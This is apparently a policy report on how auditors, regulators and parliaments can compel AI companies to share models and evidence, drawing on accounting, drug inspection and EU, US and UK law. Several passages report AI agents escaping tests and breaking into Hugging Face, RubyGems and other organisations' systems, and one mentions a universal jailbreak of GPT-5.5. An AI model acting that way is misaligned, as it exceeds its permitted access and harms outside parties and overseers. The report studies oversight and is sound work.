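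Access is also less useful if the inspector rarely acts on what it finds. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before Williams left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Those figures cover firms in all countries, and a change of leadership can temporarily slow enforcement. The PCAOB's 2026 budget kept inspections in China and Hong Kong at their existing level.

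PCAOB inspectors still had access in China in October 2026, four years after the agreement was signed. That month the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in the country, watching inspections in Shanghai and meeting senior regulators in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes this as the first visit by a head of the PCAOB and part of an effort to sustain the agreement.

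### Drugs that become illegal when a factory refuses inspection

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to inspect factories in other countries, where it cannot use an American warrant to get in. Since 2012, American law has treated a drug as adulterated if the owner or operator of the factory that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. It is illegal to sell an adulterated drug in the United States, and the FDA can turn away a shipment at the border if the drug appears to be adulterated, without proving that it is contaminated or too weak. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

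FDA guidance explains what counts as each kind of obstruction.

| Conduct | Examples |
|---|---|
| Delaying | Rejecting a proposed date without a good reason; leaving inspectors in a meeting room without records or staff; taking too long to produce documents |
| Denying | Turning down attempts to schedule an inspection; falsely claiming that the factory does not make drugs |
| Limiting | Stopping production during the visit; cutting short the time inspectors can watch it; supplying only some of the requested records, or redacting them unreasonably; preventing inspectors from taking samples |
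| Refusing | Barring inspectors from the site; ignoring the FDA's attempts to make contact |

A factory can defend itself by giving a reasonable explanation, for instance that it makes a particular drug on only a few days a month, or that inspectors must put on protective clothing before entering a sterile room.

Under the rule, partial obstruction has the same legal effect as refusing entry. The FBI could hold back some records for years while maintaining that it was cooperating, and an AI company can do much the same by admitting an evaluator on narrow terms. But a drug maker that supplies only half its records risks losing access to the American market, however cooperative it appears. The list also defines obstruction in advance, so the two sides have less to argue about during the inspection.

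### When a financial auditor cannot get the evidence

Financial auditors can also put pressure on a company by withholding a clean opinion. A clean opinion, formally called unqualified or unmodified, is the auditor's statement at the end of an audit that it considers the company's accounts fairly presented in all important respects. A scope limitation is a restriction that stops the auditor from gathering the evidence it needs. For example, a fire might have destroyed the records, or managers might refuse to let the auditor ask customers what they owe.

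Two standards govern what happens next. The PCAOB's AS 3105 applies to audits of companies listed in the United States, while many other countries use an international standard, ISA 705. Under ISA 705, the auditor considers how much the missing evidence could matter:

- If it could conceal a material error, one large enough to influence readers' decisions, but the effect would be confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*. This approves the accounts except for that part.
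- If the possible errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a *disclaimer*, which means that it gives no opinion at all.

Suppose a company reports $500 million in assets and will not let the auditor count $40 million of stock in one warehouse. The auditor might qualify its opinion on the stock and approve the rest. If the company withheld its bank records, on which almost every other figure depends, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion on the accounts.

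When managers restrict an audit, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask them to lift the restriction, raise the matter with the people who oversee them, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor should resign if that is legal and practicable, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under AS 3105, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a restriction imposed by the client significantly limits the audit.

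Listed companies try hard to avoid either result. The SEC does not accept annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it because of a scope limitation. The company has then failed to meet its duty to file audited accounts. It can eventually lose its listing, and its lenders may be able to demand early repayment. A finance director who wants to keep a file from the auditor has to weigh these consequences.

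The threat of losing a clean audit opinion works only if the auditor is willing to withhold one. The company pays the auditor and can replace it, so the auditor may give way instead. In seven of the eight audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2022, inspectors found that the accounting firm had signed off without sufficient evidence. These inspections give auditors a reason to fear doing a weak audit as well as upsetting a client.

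### Adverse inference for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose bringing this practice to AI. If a company refused access without adequate justification, auditors would draw an adverse inference, meaning they would treat the withheld evidence as unfavourable. The proposal cites AS 3105 and ISA 705 as precedents.

The two standards support a slightly milder practice, in which an auditor who disclaims an opinion does not assume that the accounts are wrong. To issue an adverse opinion, which is a finding that they are wrong, the auditor needs evidence of an error that is both material and pervasive. Investors usually draw the unfavourable conclusion themselves, as they should according to disclosure theory.

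In an AI audit, a company might claim to monitor all its internal AI agents but refuse to show the auditor the logs from one large project. An auditor following the accounting standards would report that it could not verify the claim. An auditor drawing an adverse inference would treat the project as unmonitored and assess the risk on that basis. This gives the company a stronger reason to produce the logs, but it could lead the auditor to a false conclusion if the company was protecting a customer's private data. The auditor could instead report what it had verified and state separately how much worse the risk would be if the missing logs showed a problem.

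Someone also has to decide whether the company's justification is adequate. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle access disputes quickly, so that a company cannot use them to hold up the audit. They also want fair arbitration when an auditor and a company disagree about an adverse inference. The arbitrator could be the new organisation they propose to oversee AI auditors, which would be modelled on the PCAOB and able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Decisions would have to be quick. The Justice Department's lawyers spent 14 months considering the inspector general's access to FBI files, and an AI company may release several models in that time.

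An auditor cannot draw any inference about evidence it does not know exists. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend several ways to find out whether a company has left something out:

- accounting for the company's computing power
- taking random samples from logs and from records of how the company built its models
- comparing public documents systematically with private ones
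- protecting employees who report omissions, and paying them rewards

If a company has tampered with 2 per cent of its log entries, an auditor who can recognise tampering on inspection has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of 150 entries (1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95). But the auditor must draw the sample from a complete index. If the company has also removed the entries it wants to hide from the index, a larger sample will not find them, and the auditor needs a second source, such as computing records or an employee.

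Brundage and colleagues guessed that the two highest levels might become feasible during 2027 with enough investment, at a cost of several million dollars a year for each company. Some of this can happen sooner. METR has already compared Anthropic's public and private risk reports, and a protected channel for employees mostly depends on having the right rules.

Even a well-founded adverse inference may have little effect on an AI company at present. Apollo's refusal to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was close to an accountant's disclaimer, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health care and defence, and could clarify what insurers must cover, which would give insurers more reason to ask for audits. A company that refused access might then lose contracts or pay more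 for insurance. Both penalties depend on buyers and insurers being willing to turn away a popular model.

### The OpenAI committee that can delay a release

The Safety and Security Committee on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can already require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

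The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more information before its final review had also delayed a model. He also said that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes the testimony in its review of how OpenAI has kept to the agreements.

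The informal delays may be the better example for auditors. If a model cannot be released until the committee finishes its review, an unanswered question delays the launch, so the company has a commercial reason to answer quickly. METR and Apollo cannot delay an OpenAI launch this way. Transluce comes closest, because it can complain directly to the committee if OpenAI denies it access during its pilot. The committee could then make that access a condition of release, although Transluce's published terms do not require the committee to do so.

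Outsiders know little about how well the committee uses its power. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the company changed anything as a result. The word "requested" also leaves unclear whether the company could have refused. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

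The committee's independence is also limited. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had dedicated staff. The committee can delay a release only over problems it knows about, and it depends on the company for that information. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

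### Threats that a regulator can afford to carry out

A company or government will take such a threat seriously if it expects to lose more by refusing than by cooperating. China had a lot to lose, because more than 260 Chinese companies, together worth about $1.3 trillion, were listed in the United States in August 2022, according to Axios' *With audit deal, China delisting risk ebbs — for now* (2022). If a ban had cut their value by a tenth, their shareholders would have lost $130 billion. If the chance of a ban was only one in ten, the expected loss would still have been $13 billion, more than 1,800 times the $7 million that the PwC affiliates later paid in penalties.

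Many of those shareholders were American, so carrying out the threat would have hurt the United States' own investors, and Beijing could reasonably have wondered whether Washington would do it. Congress made the threat more believable by writing the ban into law, with a fixed number of years and an annual count, so the SEC could not put off a ban because the timing was bad. But the PCAOB still had to decide whether its access was complete, and anyone who wanted to avoid a ban could press it to accept slightly less. The long test in Hong Kong, with criteria set in advance, made it harder to press the PCAOB in this way.

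The FDA has the same difficulty with medicines. If it bans imports from a factory that makes much of the country's supply of a cancer drug, patients may go without treatment. The agency has therefore exempted some drugs in short supply from its import bans, sometimes with extra testing. These exemptions protect patients, but they also mean that the maker of an essential drug has less to fear from obstructing an inspection than its competitors do.

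AI companies could gain similar protection. Once hospitals, banks and government departments rely on a model, a regulator that orders its withdrawal will disrupt all of them. Withholding permission for the next model is much less disruptive, because customers can keep using the current one. Regulators did the same when they refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels but left the cars people already owned on the road. A threat to withhold permission is also more credible if it covers a single release and the ban ends as soon as the company supplies the evidence.

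A condition on release does less to constrain how a company uses a model before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them internally. A company willing to keep its best model for its own research could refuse an auditor for months and lose only the sales.

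## What the law lets governments demand of AI companies

As of December 2026, the European Union can order an AI company to hand over documents and open its model to government testers. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has given its testing institute that power. California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to publish information about their safety work, and New York City requires audits of hiring software. These laws do little to help an evaluator when an AI company refuses access.

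### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act covers companies that put AI models on the European market, including companies based elsewhere. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies must test these models adversarially, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents.

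These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required.

The Commission can now proceed in stages. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it sets the deadline. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company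 to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million.

The cap on fines is the same whether a company breaks the Act's safety rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. That is an improvement on EU competition law, where the cap for obstructing an inspection is a tenth of the cap for running a cartel. If hiding evidence lowers a company's chance of the main fine by *d*, and the Commission has a chance *p* of catching the concealment, then with equal caps the company comes out ahead only when *d* > *p*, instead of *d* > *p*/10. When *p* is 50%, for example, hiding evidence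 has to lower the chance of the main fine by more than 50 percentage points, instead of five. A company that fears losing the European market more than a fine still has a stronger reason to hide evidence than this calculation implies.

These articles do not let officials enter a company's offices unannounced, as competition inspectors can. The Act also does not require the Commission's approval before a company releases a model, so a company can launch one while officials are still reading its documents. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it may see far more than METR could publish about Anthropic, and the public may learn none of it.

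The AI Office may also struggle to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's first formal requests for information went to more than 30 providers, roughly one for each member of the unit. Outside experts could help, but many of those qualified already evaluate the same companies by invitation.

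### What the code of practice adds for outside evaluators

The AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models but does not require them to hire outside evaluators. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise to have qualified independent evaluators examine each systemic risk before release, with two main exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

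Signatories also promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. If Facebook had made such a promise, the New York University researchers could have cited it when the company closed their accounts.

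The code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice, which leaves companies much room to interpret it. Companies could also abuse the exception for a failed search by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta declined in 2025. A company that has not signed must still comply with the Act, but can choose another way to show that it does. The code gives evaluators no right to demand access. If a company refuses, an evaluator can only hope that the Commission will treat the refusal as evidence against the company.

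### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

In its first requests, the Commission asked companies how they secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. A second set of inquiries concerns the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model, during testing, gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies.

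OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which is the kind of case Article 91 is meant for. The AI Office can order a company to supply what is missing and can fine it for a misleading answer, whereas a guest evaluator who gets an incomplete file can only complain or leave.

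The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that by early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the Commission was more cautious in public, saying it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Almost five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the inquiry had not moved beyond written questions.

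The companies may have a defence in Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers have argued that both incidents fall within this exclusion because they happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when something enters the market. On that reading, an unreleased model is not yet a product, even if it has broken into someone else's computers.

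The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that the duties for the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act's text gives this view some support. Article 55 requires companies to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Another provision requires them to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the computing threshold, which may be before training ends. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act covered nothing before release.

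Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's real servers, but the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave. A court could decide that an accidental escape is still laboratory testing, in which case the company would benefit from having failed to contain its model.

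Stanciuc's report describes another route, in which the Commission treats the break-ins as evidence that the companies assessed risk badly during internal research. I find this more promising than calling the escapes real-world tests, because it rests on a duty that Article 55 expressly connects with development. The Commission would still have to overcome the general exclusion, and no court has ruled on the question. If the companies win, the EU's powers will be weakest during training and internal use, which is also when outside evaluators have the least access.

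A company could also respond to an order by switching models. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warned in Soares's article that providers can announce they have shut a model down and are using a different one. The Commission would then have power over a model nobody uses and would have to start again with the new one.

### American laws that require publication

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet that last requirement by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

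SB 53 also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, justify the removal and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's attorney general could seek that version in an investigation, but METR could not. The law also gives no evaluator a right to test a model.

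The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005 per cent of revenue, or one six-hundredth of the maximum EU fine. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious risks, and their reports could reveal evidence that a published framework omits. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

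New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not require an outside audit.

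An Illinois bill goes further and would have someone verify that companies follow their own safety policies. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, endorsed the bill in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Such an audit could catch a company that violates its policy, but a company could make the audit easier to pass by committing to less.

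Congress could also override state laws. In April the Republican representative Jay Obernolte was close to releasing a bill that would do so. The Democrat Sam Liccardo declined to co-sponsor it because he thought it lacked critical safety requirements. Another federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create the kind of power that American testers lack by requiring developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would forbid them to deploy a model without complying, with penalties of at least $1 million a day.

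### Federal requests and agreements

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers of the largest AI models report their training plans and the results of their own adversarial tests to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The US government now relies mostly on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to major new models before and after release. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling a commitment under the accord, so the accord may have helped evaluators gain access, but an evaluator cannot go to court to enforce that commitment.

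Outsiders also cannot fully examine the government's arrangements. The White House declined to publish its framework for AI security. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) first reported a letter in which organisations on both the left and the right asked for the framework's release.

AI companies can find it hard to refuse a voluntary agreement with the US government. The government is an important customer, and earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. When the White House asked Anthropic in September to keep new models from the UK institute, the company appears to have complied. Such pressure can work faster than a statute, but officials can use it for any purpose, including denying an evaluator access.

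American authorities also have general powers to demand records. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it asked OpenAI, Meta and five other companies how they tested chatbots for harm to children. Florida sent criminal subpoenas to OpenAI in April 2026 after a gunman used ChatGPT to plan a shooting at a university. These powers produce documents about a particular problem, often after someone has been hurt, so they are a poor substitute for testing the next model.

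### New York City's audit law and employers who decided it did not apply

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a compulsory audit can fail when the audited party decides whether it needs one. Since July 2023, employers in the city have not been allowed to use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

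The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law does not forbid employers to use a tool with a lower ratio.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's narrow interpretation, a tool's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. An employer can therefore conclude that it needs no audit because its recruiters give the score no more weight than a candidate's experience. Outsiders cannot see how much weight the recruiters give the score.

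For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent). Some of the other employers may not have used such a tool, so these figures are not compliance rates. The researchers could not tell whether employers that posted nothing were breaking the law, a problem they call "null compliance".

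Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover it. Dye described this disclosure problem in 1985. Here, an employer that published nothing could give the innocent explanation that it fell outside the city's definition.

The city enforced the law weakly. Its consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found 17 possible cases. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

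AI developers would find it harder to define themselves as outside the scope of SB 53 or the AI Act, because both use measures such as computing power, which a regulator can check against other records. But the AI Act has an exclusion for research, so a company that can describe months of internal use as testing still has some control over whether the rules apply.

### The UK institute's access depends on goodwill

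The UK AI Security Institute has tested more advanced models than almost any other public body, but it has no legal power to make a company share one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that giving it that power would require legislation. They count 17 days between the report of the White House's request to withhold models in September and the restoration of access.

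The institute also cannot make a company wait for it to finish testing. In April, it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed this. According to Transformer, the institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model. The fix may have worked, but the public had no evidence of this beyond OpenAI's own statement.

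Ministers make companies' refusals harder to notice by declining to comment on tests. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That policy may reassure companies that share models in confidence, but it also protects a company that shares nothing. The public learned from the Financial Times in September that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, then raised the report with the prime minister in the House of Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

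Two parliamentary committees have since pressed the government on the subject. In a letter dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, said senior officials told the committee on 13 October that the government had not decided how or when it would act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

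Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its own conclusions on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on safety claims and any power to halt deployment. It also notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A new law would therefore probably have to make access a condition of selling in Britain, as Congress made it a condition of listing in New York for Chinese companies. But Britain is a smaller market, so a company would have less to lose by leaving.

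The government's position had changed little by December. In a written answer of 3 December, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the government said that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". It did not name the models or claim that the institute tests all of them. The questioner had also asked whether ministers had discussed Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and proposals to let the US government halt AI development temporarily. The government mentioned general talks on AI but addressed neither point.

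### The committee's request for METR's unredacted report

On 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Byrne gave the company until 4 December. He also wanted to know the basis for each redaction and would accept the missing material in another form, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

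Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She said the redactions had removed confidential information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers, so the company was "not able to provide" either the report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

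She gave one reason for all the redactions, so the committee still could not judge them separately. In her letter, she also called METR's findings serious. She pointed to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed principles for AI safety legislation, but legislators who wanted to follow them would not have the evidence they had just requested.

In a letter replying the same day, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December, and as of 6 December that deadline had not passed.

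Anthropic's argument does not cover Byrne's second request. The risk that rivals will read the report is a reason not to publish it, but White did not explain why 11 MPs should not read it in private. Anthropic could answer that committees leak, or that a committee might later publish the report. But it could reduce both risks by letting a few members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies, as other industries do with outside reviewers.

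### The power to send for papers, and Six4Three

The committee has so far only made requests, but the Commons' Standing Order No. 152 gives it the formal power to "send for persons, papers and records". Anyone who refuses may be in contempt of Parliament, but the committee cannot punish them itself. It has to report the matter to the whole House, which has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880. In 2019 the House admonished Dominic Cummings, a political adviser who had refused to give evidence about misinformation to a committee. He received no other penalty and was working in Downing Street within months.

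Foreign companies are even harder to reach. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before the Commons' digital committee in 2018 while it was investigating Facebook, and the committee could not force him to come from California.

The same committee did obtain Facebook's internal documents that year, from Six4Three, a small American software company that had received them through its lawsuit against Facebook in California. The court had sealed them. When the company's founder, Ted Kramer, visited London in November, the committee's chair, Damian Collins, ordered him to hand them over. The Observer reported that the serjeant at arms, a Commons official, went to Kramer's hotel with a final warning and a two-hour deadline, and that Kramer was told he risked a fine or prison. He gave up the documents, and the committee published about 250 pages of them on 5 December 2018.

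Collins succeeded because Kramer, who had the papers, was in London and believed the threat. The threat was already doubtful, because the House had not punished anyone in this way for a long time. Kramer also had to explain himself to the Californian court, because the British order did not release him from that court's order.

Byrne has no such opportunity yet. His committee could order White to attend, but she may not have the unredacted report, which her employer in San Francisco controls. METR has a copy, but it is also American and would break its agreement with Anthropic by sharing it. Anthropic could also argue against giving the committee a confidential copy, because Collins's committee published documents that a court had sealed in the Six4Three case. A written promise from Byrne's committee not to publish the report would help to answer that objection.

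### Four questions for each regime

The table sets out what each law or arrangement allows in December 2026.

| Regime | Can it compel access? | Can it set the timing? | Can it see the unredacted evidence? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, to documents and models, though its reach over unreleased models is disputed | It sets deadlines for access, but a company need not delay its launch | Yes, in confidence | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but does not approve releases in advance |
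| EU code of practice | No; signatories promise access to outside evaluators | It recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations | Evaluators have no guarantee | No |
| California's SB 53 | No; it requires publication and reports to the state | It sets deadlines for reports, not for testing | The attorney general could seek it in an investigation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No right to test models; it requires publication and incident reports | It sets deadlines for reports, not for testing | Outside evaluators have no right to it | No |
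| US testing agreements and White House accord | No | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No, although officials can ask a company to wait |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | Only what companies choose to share | No |
| UK select committee | It can order people to produce papers, but has little hold over anyone abroad | It sets deadlines that it can barely enforce | Anthropic had refused as of 4 December | No |
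| New York City's Local Law 144 | It requires an audit, but employers judge whether the law covers them | Yes, an audit within the year before use | The public sees only a summary | It bans unaudited hiring tools, with weak enforcement |
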